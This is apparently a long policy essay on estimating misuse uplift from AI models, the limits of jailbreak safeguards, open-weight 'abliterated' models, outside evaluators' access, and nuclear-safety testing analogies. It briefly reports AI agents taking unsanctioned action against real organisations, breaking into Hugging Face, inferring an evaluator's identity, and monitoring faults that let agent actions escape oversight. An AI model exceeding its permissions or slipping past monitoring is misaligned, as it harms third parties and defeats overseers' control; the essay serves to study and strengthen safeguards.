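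One small trial measured all three situations in the uplift model. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search, even though Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems.

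This suggests that a jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still give the user almost no uplift. However, each group had only about eight people, the task was only to write a plan, and Anthropic tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks impair the model as much, and the UK AI Security Institute's testers have found some that hardly impaired it. The study is worth repeating with more people and better jailbreaks because it replaces several expert guesses with a measurement.

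Refusal counts are a poor substitute for such measurements. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested six combinations of a biology assistant and an added safeguard, and two met its standard for telling dual-use requests from benign ones. In both, the selectivity came from the underlying Claude model's refusals, and the added safeguard contributed nothing or made selectivity slightly worse. None of the automated graders was reliable enough to establish what information remained in an answer, so Mahato does not claim that the safeguards reduced biological risk.

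Given this uncertainty, Anthropic declined to put a number on the risk in its ASL-3 report, arguing that no solid real-world statistics exist to support one. It aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the most likely routes to harm. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model. They are right if developers use it to find out which inputs matter most, but it is much less suitable for proving that an AI system adds 50 deaths a year rather than 200.

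### Attackers who change their plans

The uplift model also depends on assumptions about how attackers behave. One is that they make a constant number of attempts per year, each independent of the others. Another is that they send requests at a steady daily rate, and that these are the same requests, in the same order, that they would send to an unguarded model. A third is that AI affects their chances of success only by changing how much time they need. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them conservative.

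Uplift can be difficult to estimate accurately because it is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in an assumption can cause a large error in the result. In the example, the uplift is 0.0017 − 0.0012, or 0.0005. If releasing the model prompted a third more people to try, the yearly risk with the safeguarded model would rise by a third while the baseline stayed the same, and the uplift would more than double.

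Attackers in the calculation also keep using the AI model when they would do better without it. If the safeguards tripled the time needed, someone who worked for 26 weeks would get only as far as they would in about nine weeks with the unguarded model. Their chance of success would be roughly 0.006, compared with 0.010 without AI. The calculated uplift would be about −0.0004, as if releasing the model made the public safer. Some attackers may waste months this way, but a developer shouldn't count on it. The developer can avoid the problem by never letting p_post fall below p_none.

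A blocked attacker may also turn to another company's model, as FAR.AI warns in its *AI Security Leaderboard*, so the choice of baseline matters. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Anthropic's ASL-3 report uses the tools attackers had in 2023 as its baseline. Clymer and colleagues compare the world with a model to the world without it, which could still include competing models.

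If the baseline includes competitors' models, two companies could release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, and each could truthfully report that its model added almost nothing to the risk from the other. A fixed baseline such as Anthropic's avoids this, although a company can't use it to estimate how much risk it would remove by withdrawing its model. A developer should therefore publish its baseline with its estimate.

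### When a few answers are enough

The safeguards in the example work because attackers need dozens of answers and lose time getting each one. An attacker who needed only ten would lose about 27 hours, less than a working week. If those ten answers contained most of the useful help, the safeguards would remove very little of the uplift.

Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. Anthropic's analysis has the same gap because it assumes that novices need substantial guidance over weeks or months, and provisionally leaves out threats that don't involve such long use. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely and says its protection against it is weaker.

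This assumption is reasonable for a novice seeking a biological weapon, since laboratory work goes wrong in ways no one can foresee. It is weaker for someone who has most of the skills and needs help with only one step. It is weakest in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out part of an attack itself and harm can follow within hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question. For these harms, the important measure is how often the first successful request gets through.

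### How long does an estimate last?

An estimate made before release soon goes out of date, because far more people can search for jailbreaks once the model is released. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer release the model only if the estimate is below the threshold, continue red-teaming afterwards, and respond within a month if the estimate is heading above the threshold. The developer can respond by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The AI Security Institute describes the continued testing as a "continuous signal of risk".

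One month is an arbitrary choice, and a simulation tests whether it is short enough. Simulated attackers start their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. It rises gradually because attackers who are already partway through an attempt still have work to do after the jailbreak appears.

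The developer needs up to one of those three months to respond, which leaves two to notice the problem. That may be enough for a jailbreak posted on a public forum, but not for one that a small group keeps to itself. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try. A developer whose estimate was already close to the threshold would have less than three months, and a response that takes a month would be too late for a harm that takes days. Each developer therefore has to run the simulation with its own inputs.

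Anthropic's success with rapid retraining suggests that developers can often respond well within a month. In its report, Anthropic expects most classifier adjustments to take one to ten days. Fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months, though, and Anthropic expects some attacks to get around retraining entirely. If a developer can't fix the problem within a month, the one-month rule would require it to restrict access to a product that people are paying for, and retraining experiments can't show that it would do so.

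Short gaps in protection still raise the average risk. Anthropic expects public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, with an uplift of 0.0065 on those days and 0.0005 on all others, the average uplift is between 0.0011 and 0.0017, two to three times the figure for working safeguards. This probably overstates the risk, since an attacker can't do a month's work in one day. But attackers who save the answers they get would keep some of the benefit after the developer closes the gap.

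Some events should prompt a new estimate immediately. Anthropic's report lists several, and each affects a particular input to the uplift model.

| Event | Input that may have changed |
|---|---|
| A new model, or one with significantly different capabilities | p_pre and Q |
| A new product, or a new form of access such as letting customers train the model further | E(r) |
| A highly effective universal jailbreak becomes public | E(r) |
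| Someone leaks the credentials of an organisation that is exempt from the classifiers | E(r), which falls to almost zero for whoever has them |
| Jailbreaks sell for more than the bug bounty pays | E(r), because finders have less reason to report them |
| New evidence that attackers need less help, or less time | p_pre and Q |
| More people appear willing to try | a |

If Anthropic learns of a change that could seriously weaken its argument, it promises to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. It also reviews the whole argument at least once a year. The risk estimate also needs recalculating if a developer loosens a classifier to reduce false positives, which changes E(r), or if steps that don't involve AI become easier, which raises p_none. A repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models would be another good reason to recalculate. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues'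 study expected 7 per cent of people with AI to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, but given their record, running the trial would be better than relying on the forecast.

### Models with public weights

None of this works for an open-weight model, because users can remove its trained refusals and run it without the developer's other safeguards. Evading the safeguards then takes almost no time, so p_post equals p_pre, and the uplift in the example is 0.0065 from the day of release.

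The safety case fails as well, because the developer can no longer claim that the safeguards will stay in place or that it can correct a problem within a month. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have.

In April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre on terrorism privately demonstrated models without safeguards to US lawmakers. Nickel (2026), in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI*, reports that some were "abliterated", meaning someone had disabled the mechanism that makes them refuse. In the centre's research, users asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Representative Gabe Evans said models without safeguards also answered a question about how to make a nuclear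 bomb.

The demonstration shows that people can remove refusals and that the resulting models are easy to obtain. It doesn't measure uplift, because the reported account doesn't compare the answers with what an attacker could find elsewhere or include an expert assessment of their accuracy. A model with its refusals removed will answer a question about nuclear weapons whether or not it can give useful information, so the danger depends on its capabilities.

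For an open-weight model, the important evidence is therefore a pre-release evaluation of its capabilities without safeguards. If the model would provide too much uplift, the developer can try to remove the dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering the training data, or keep the weights private. Governments can also make attacks harder. The specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median estimate of 1.25 per cent for the yearly risk of an epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also had to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Only the screening would still work against a model whose weights were already public. The 0.4 per cent estimate assumes both sets of measures,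 so it doesn't show how much screening would achieve alone.

An open-weight model also changes the estimates for closed ones. If an open-weight model as capable as the one in the example were released, each attempt would have a 0.0077 chance of success whether or not the closed model existed. The closed model's uplift would fall to zero without any improvement in its safeguards, even though the risk to the public would be more than four times as high as before.

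## Who should check the developer's results, and with what access?

A developer that estimates its own model's uplift also chooses the testers, the experts and the baseline. It can make those choices in good faith and still get a figure that is too low, and nobody outside the company could tell. An outside check can help, but people call several kinds of check "independent", and each detects different faults.

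### Repeating a test, running a new one, or auditing the developer

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that third-party assessors can confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods, or supply extra expertise. They can repeat the developer's tests, run new ones, or audit its testing methods and conclusions.

An outsider who repeats the bakery's test with the same 24 questions and grading rules could catch a miscount, an overly generous grader, or a classifier with stricter settings than the one customers will use. But the repeated test would have any gaps that the original questions had. The NNSA's check of the nuclear classifier's labels was close to this kind of repeat.

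A new test can find attacks that the developer never considered. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates software for its users. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. These flaws concerned the security of users' accounts, but misuse safeguards can also fail when an attacker combines weaknesses that look harmless separately.

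An audit can reveal that a good safeguard isn't running where it should. In March 2026, a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), describes a labelling fault that could let agent traffic escape monitoring. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice it. The same fault could keep real traffic from reaching a misuse classifier, and the classifier could still score perfectly on every test prompt because the test would send prompts straight to it.

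If the budget covers only one check, a new adversarial test is probably the best choice, since it comes closest to what an attacker would do. However, only an audit can reveal whether the developer left bad results out of its report or loosened the classifier a week after the test.

### What each level of access can answer

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can a customer get past all the safeguards together? | Which safeguard stopped a failed attempt |
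| Safeguards switched off one at a time | How much does each safeguard add? | Whether the released product uses the same settings |
| Classifier scores | How close did a blocked request come to getting through? | Whether the classifier sees all the traffic |
| Logs | Where does the safeguard run, and what happens after it flags something? | Harmful conversations that nobody flagged |
| Staff and internal documents | What did the developer leave out, and does practice match policy? | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

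A tester who can switch off safeguards one at a time can find out whether they miss the same requests. Suppose the tester sends 1,000 harmful requests (the numbers are invented). With the classifier off, 100 get past the model's trained refusal. With the refusal training removed, 100 get past the classifier. If the two failed independently, about 10 would get past both, but the tester finds that 60 do. The classifier stops 90 per cent of all the requests but only 40 per cent of those the model would otherwise have answered. A tester with only the public interface would see the 60 successes but could not tell that another similar classifier might add very little.

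Classifier scores show the margin of safety, meaning how far above the blocking threshold harmful requests score. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer blocks everything above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a classifier that scores every harmful request at 0.95 and one that scores them all at 0.52 both have a detection rate of 100 per cent. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.6 to reduce false positives, the second classifier no longer detects any harmful requests.

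OpenAI has given the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) several of these kinds of access. TMCnet reports that the institute received internal policies, prototypes and model versions with some protections lifted when it tested safeguards against biological misuse. It could also see the monitoring model's intermediate reasoning, and the two teams met weekly. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to retraining and changes to engineering and policy enforcement. That is a useful result, but it is unclear from the total how many of the flaws AISI could have found as an ordinary customer.

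Logs are harder to share because they contain customers' conversations. The problem with access to staff is that people may be afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from staff who are afraid.

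### Who could do the checking?

| Evaluator | Expertise | Clearance | Funding | Power to demand access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and the national laboratories | Nuclear weapons | Yes | US government | Worked with Anthropic as partners | Very limited, because of secrecy |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity and AI agents, among other fields | Staff can hold US clearance | US government | None under its voluntary agreements | Publishes some results |
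| AISI | Breaking safeguards, biology and cyber | Staff can hold British clearance | British government | None under its voluntary agreements | Publishes results but withholds sensitive methods |
| Private evaluators | AI testing, and biology at some | Depends on the person | Donations, or fees from developers | Only what the contract gives them | Depends on the contract |
| Academics | Deep knowledge of a subject | Depends on the person | Universities and grants, or fees from developers | None | Wide, unless they sign an agreement |

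No candidate is strong on every criterion. The NNSA can recognise a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons but can tell the public very little about it. Academics can usually publish what they like, but without an agreement they can use only the public interface, and a developer may suspend their accounts for imitating a malicious user. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluation contracts include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. Academics without a contract would need a similar public promise.

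The two government institutes have technical skill and don't depend on developers for money. AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams. In November 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that their jailbreaks produced answers the safeguards should have prevented. But developers give the institutes access voluntarily, so a company that disliked the results could offer less next time.

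### Time, money and permission to publish

Private evaluators are in an even weaker position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, evaluated GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but it got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time available.

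Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. NPR reports that no such mandates exist, but Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

The most obvious conflict of interest is financial. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, so Faculty's staff will work inside Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to companies under a separate business relationship. More than 100 AI researchers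 signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture seems to fail.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free computing power. It has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It also shares a research centre with some of the developers' staff, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A pooled fund would solve the problem of payment, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access, because a developer could choose a friendlier evaluator next time.

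Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so banning everyone with a past connection would exclude many of the best testers. Banning only those with current commercial ties would exclude far fewer and still deal with the most serious conflict of interest.

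Developers can also control what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that lets the developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent. Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but readers may need the same information to judge the risk. Evaluators can also soften a report without any threat from the developer. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

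An individual tester has even less influence. An unnamed AI company hired David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. He told the New York Times that the chatbot gave him detailed help with planning a biological attack, including answers to questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company made some of the changes he suggested, but he considered them insufficient. Wilkins recounts in *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* that Relman refused to name the company or the pathogen for fear that someone would try the attack.

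Anthropic's head of safety policy responded that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act, and OpenAI made a similar argument. The laboratory trial of novices suggests they may be right. But outsiders can't test the objection or the fix without knowing which product is involved, so the company faces no public pressure to do more. Relman's decision not to name the product is reasonable as long as his only choices are to tell everyone or no one. If testers could report confidentially to a body with the power to demand a better fix, they could name the product without alerting attackers to it. Charnock and colleagues propose something like this for embedded evaluators, who would take serious concerns to a senior safety employee, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company still didn't respond.

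### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can answer some questions only by working on a developer's premises, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. They can then test the live system instead of a copy prepared for them, and ask the engineer who built the system about unexpected findings. They also already know the system if an incident occurs. This arrangement takes up the developer's staff time, creates legal risk for the developer and exposes its trade secrets. Evaluators who stay for a long time may also become too close to the developer's staff, so colleagues who work elsewhere should review their findings.

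The paper recommends embedding evaluators with the developer continuously and publishing detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would control the text, and the developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Actual arrangements have varied.

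| Start | Company | Evaluators | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic | One METR researcher for three weeks | METR published its findings but removed some context without marking each omission |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | One researcher each from METR and Redwood for three weeks | A broad summary of a 61-page report, with no right to disclose redactions |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood for six days over three visits | A detailed report, from which OpenAI could redact non-public information |
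| October 2026 | Anthropic | Six METR staff | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Apollo Research, with six people for four months, and three other organisations | Two reports from Apollo, which can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The early pilots found flaws, including one at OpenAI that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, as Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Continuous access would let the evaluators return the following week and check.

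Anthropic's agreement with METR goes furthest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues, with good reason, that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo's access covers selected models and records, and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use.

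So far, the deepest access has mostly gone to evaluators who study whether models misbehave, rather than whether people can misuse them. Charnock and colleagues also focus on how developers use AI internally. Anthropic has three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Faculty's work will include tests of model safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), but Faculty has the conflicts of interest described above.

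Even METR can't see customer data, which protects privacy but prevents METR from searching real conversations for harmful requests that the classifiers missed. Anthropic could instead plant test conversations in the traffic, without showing METR anything customers wrote.

### What outside access puts at risk

If a tester can switch off a model's safeguards, an attacker who steals the tester's credentials gets the unguarded model.

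A 2026 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, maps different kinds of access against different threats. According to Bug.hr's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*, many of the biggest risks the report identified are familiar: stolen or mishandled credentials, access that nobody withdraws when the work ends, and users with more privileges than they need. Laboratories, evaluators and governments also define secure access differently, which leaves gaps that a hostile state could exploit. RUSI wants formal international rules, but individual developers could fix many of these problems sooner with expiring credentials and narrower permissions.

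Working on site removes some of the risk. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators used company devices that never left the building, so there was no remote login to steal. But people on site overhear conversations and learn how a company trains its models, and they may later work for a competitor. Anthropic therefore withholds its model architecture from METR in most cases. METR's team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. For the public, a stolen model without safeguards is probably worse than a leaked trade secret, which favours on-site work for the most dangerous tests. However, small evaluators and academics may not be able to spare people for it.

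The model being tested can be a security risk too. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). In an earlier experiment, an agent in a closed test environment inferred AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite initial countermeasures. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. If a well-funded government institute needs such changes, a small non-profit is unlikely to be able to test the most capable models safely on its own computers.

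### Can anyone but a government check a nuclear safeguard?

The strongest argument for leaving checks of nuclear safeguards to governments is that graders need secret knowledge of how weapons work to tell whether a model has given real help or only convincing nonsense. A private auditor without that knowledge can't write realistic questions, judge the answers or notice that the classifier's list of warning signs leaves out the most important one. Giving auditors the knowledge would spread it to more people, and publishing their evidence would spread it further. A company can hire experienced virologists to check safeguards against biological weapons, but nobody can lawfully hire an uncleared expert in secret nuclear weapon designs.

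One argument for private auditors is that much of the safeguard has nothing to do with weapons design. An auditor needs no nuclear secrets to find out whether the classifier runs on all traffic, how many flags reviewers discard, whether a banned user can open a new account, or whether the developer released the version it tested. A government may also have interests of its own. The NNSA helped build Anthropic's classifier, and a later dispute over military use of Claude put the company's work with the agency in doubt. If the only qualified checker can withdraw for political reasons, the safeguard may go unchecked for years.

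The argument for government control is convincing for the questions and the grading, but much weaker for everything else. A private auditor could inspect the logs and account checks and attack the safeguards on a stand-in subject. The NNSA would then try the successful attacks on secret questions and grade the answers. The auditor could publish most of its evidence, but the NNSA might be able to publish only a verdict and the number of questions it asked. Readers would have to trust that verdict, but it would cover much less of the safeguard than if the NNSA had checked everything in secret.

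## What proof does the nuclear industry require of its own safeguards?

A nuclear safeguard can fail by accident, such as when a pump breaks or a program has a bug, or because someone attacks it. Regulators want different evidence for each kind of failure. Engineers test equipment and estimate how often it fails by accident, while guards defend the plant against a mock assault to test it against attack. An AI misuse safeguard resembles both cases, because it is software that must react correctly to rare events and people try to defeat it.

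### Adding up the ways a plant can fail

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what else would have to go wrong, and multiply the probabilities along each chain. In an invented example, a reactor's main cooling pump fails once in ten years, its backup fails one time in 100, and the emergency shutdown system fails one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three happen together about once in 10 million years.

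Now suppose that one main pump failure in 1,000 results from a flood that also disables the other two systems. That flood alone would cause an accident about once in 10,000 years, a thousand times as often. The estimated accident rate depends heavily on whether the analysts have found the shared causes. AI developers have the same problem when a model's refusals and its classifier miss the same requests.

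The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, is giving these calculations more weight. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that under the older licensing rules they largely complement other requirements. Under Part 53, a voluntary route for new reactors that the NRC affirmed in March 2026, the calculations are central to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning.

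In Britain, the burden of proof is on the operator, which has to make a safety case. When the Sizewell B reactor was being planned with software to protect it from major accidents, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator had made an acceptable case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

The inspectorate's successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has a guide for assessing such cases, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, which includes a principle specific to these systems. In practice, operators present two "legs" of evidence. The first, production excellence, shows that the manufacturer specified, built and tested the system well. The second, independent confidence-building measures, checks whether the finished system is fit for its purpose. Slides by EDF Energy (2024), which runs British nuclear plants, list options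 for the second leg, including analysing the code, examining maintenance records and testing the system without reference to its internal design.

EDF assigns the second leg to the plant's operator or its agent, so the work is independent of the manufacturer but not of the company that wants to run the plant. ONR then does its own checks. In March 2024, for example, its inspectors examined how the manufacturer Framatome was testing the protection software for Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in England (ONR, 2024). An AI developer usually both builds and operates its safeguard, so no separate customer has a reason to carry out the second leg.

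In a report on safety software, ONR and other regulators say it is widely accepted that an assessment can't be limited to checking and testing the finished code, because the quality of the specification and design work matters too. METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring supports applying this to AI, since METR found a labelling fault that tests of the classifier alone would have missed.

### How many tests show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000?

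IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets four levels of reliability. To reach the highest, a system that acts only when something goes wrong must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 / 0.0001, or 30,000, tests without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at ten minutes a test |
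|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | nearly 6 years |

If a single test failed, demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 tests. In practice, engineers would fix the fault and then have to restart the test count from zero.

The calculation also requires tests that represent real demands and a reliable way to recognise every failure. Engineers therefore draw the tests at random from a distribution that matches the conditions the system will face. At Dungeness B, an older British station, a data processing and control system passed 395 statistical tests without a failure, which gave at least 98 per cent confidence that it met its safety claim. That result fits a claim of no more than one failure in 100 demands, which is far easier to demonstrate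 than one in 10,000.

Random tests can also find faults that engineers didn't think to look for. A case study in REF 2021, a British assessment of university research, describes statistical tests on turret-control software that had already been through standard industry tests. The statistical tests found every fault that the standard ones had found, and some new ones. According to the case study, which was written to show the research's impact, this helped persuade nuclear engineers and the regulator of the method's value.

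Sizewell B's operator also planned extensive tests of the plant's main protection system as one part of the safety justification. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a programme for the second half of that year to run a representative set of the equipment on a purpose-built test rig.

The plant's design paired that system with a second one that used no computers. The computer-based primary system was to protect against all faults, and the secondary system against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the primary system fails in one demand in 10,000 and the secondary in one in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail in one demand in 10 million. Showing this directly would take about 30 million tests of the pair, but testing each system separately would take only about 33,000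 in total. The difference in technology makes independence more plausible, but engineers still have to rule out shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply.

AI developers could use the same idea by backing up a classifier with an identity check or a DNA supplier's customer screening, either of which would probably fail for different reasons than the classifier.

### The limits of testing

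Some safety requirements are far stricter than any test programme could demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they wrote their best-known paper in response to requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

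Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that developers may sometimes achieve ultrahigh reliability but can't prove that they have. If all you know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, you can give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be confident after a short test that it will run for a billion hours without failing, you would have to be almost that confident before the test.

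Developers can add other evidence, such as a record of good engineering or several versions of a program written by separate teams. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can measure how much reliability this evidence adds with anything like the precision needed. They advise engineers to be wary of designs whose safety depends on claims that nobody can check. Sizewell B's secondary system shows how a design can require less of its software.

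The problem persists. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way. Research for ONR concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

Modest claims can still be proved. The published miss rates of AI classifiers are mostly between 0.3 and about 5 per cent, and a few thousand tests, which a developer can run in a day, are enough to check a figure in that range. For AI, making the tests represent what the safeguard will face is harder than running enough of them.

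### A mock attack on a power plant

Regulators start by defining the adversary that a nuclear site's protection must be able to defeat, because random tests can't show whether guards would stop an intelligent attacker. This adversary is called the design basis threat. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes it as a set of adversary characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms and tactics. American power plants must protect against sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel facilities that handle weapons-usable material must also protect against theft.

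The NRC keeps the details secret and revises them from time to time. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, it assumed a larger attacking force, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC.

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991. Its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says each site used to have one about every eight years, and the interval fell to three years after 2001. US law now requires evaluations at least every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable, and the NRC must limit conflicts of interest.

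In the 2025 inspections, NRC staff first toured each plant and used a model of it to work through possible attacks. They and advisers from US special operations forces then wrote scenarios to exploit possible weaknesses. About two weeks later, a mock adversary force tried to carry out the scenarios with laser equipment and simulated explosives. One group of guards defended the plant in the exercise while another continued its normal security duties.

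The attackers aimed to simulate destroying a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or spent fuel. The NRC scored the exercises as follows.

| Outcome | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the protective strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
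| Indeterminate | An anomaly, such as a mistake in running the exercise, made the result unreliable | 0 |
| Ineffective | The guards failed to carry out the strategy effectively | 2 |

Two of the 33 exercises were ineffective, which is about 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from under 1 to about 20 per cent. This is not the chance that a real attack would succeed, because the NRC chose scenarios to probe weaknesses and the exercises took place at different sites. Like red-teaming, the exercises are better at finding faults than at measuring a failure rate.

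Operators must correct the faults, taking temporary measures in the meantime where necessary. All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to "Green" findings, the lowest of the NRC's four grades of significance, which seems lenient for exercises the defenders lost. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), by the NRC's executive director for operations, offers a partial explanation: simulations and pauses can distort a result.

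### Interrupting an attack and stopping it

Security engineers often summarise a site's protection with a simple formula:

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Interruption means guards confront the attackers before they reach their goal, and neutralisation means the guards then stop them. The probability of neutralisation applies only to attacks that the guards have interrupted, so the system's effectiveness is the product of the two probabilities. If the probability of interruption is 0.9 and that of neutralisation is 0.8, the system is 72 per cent effective.

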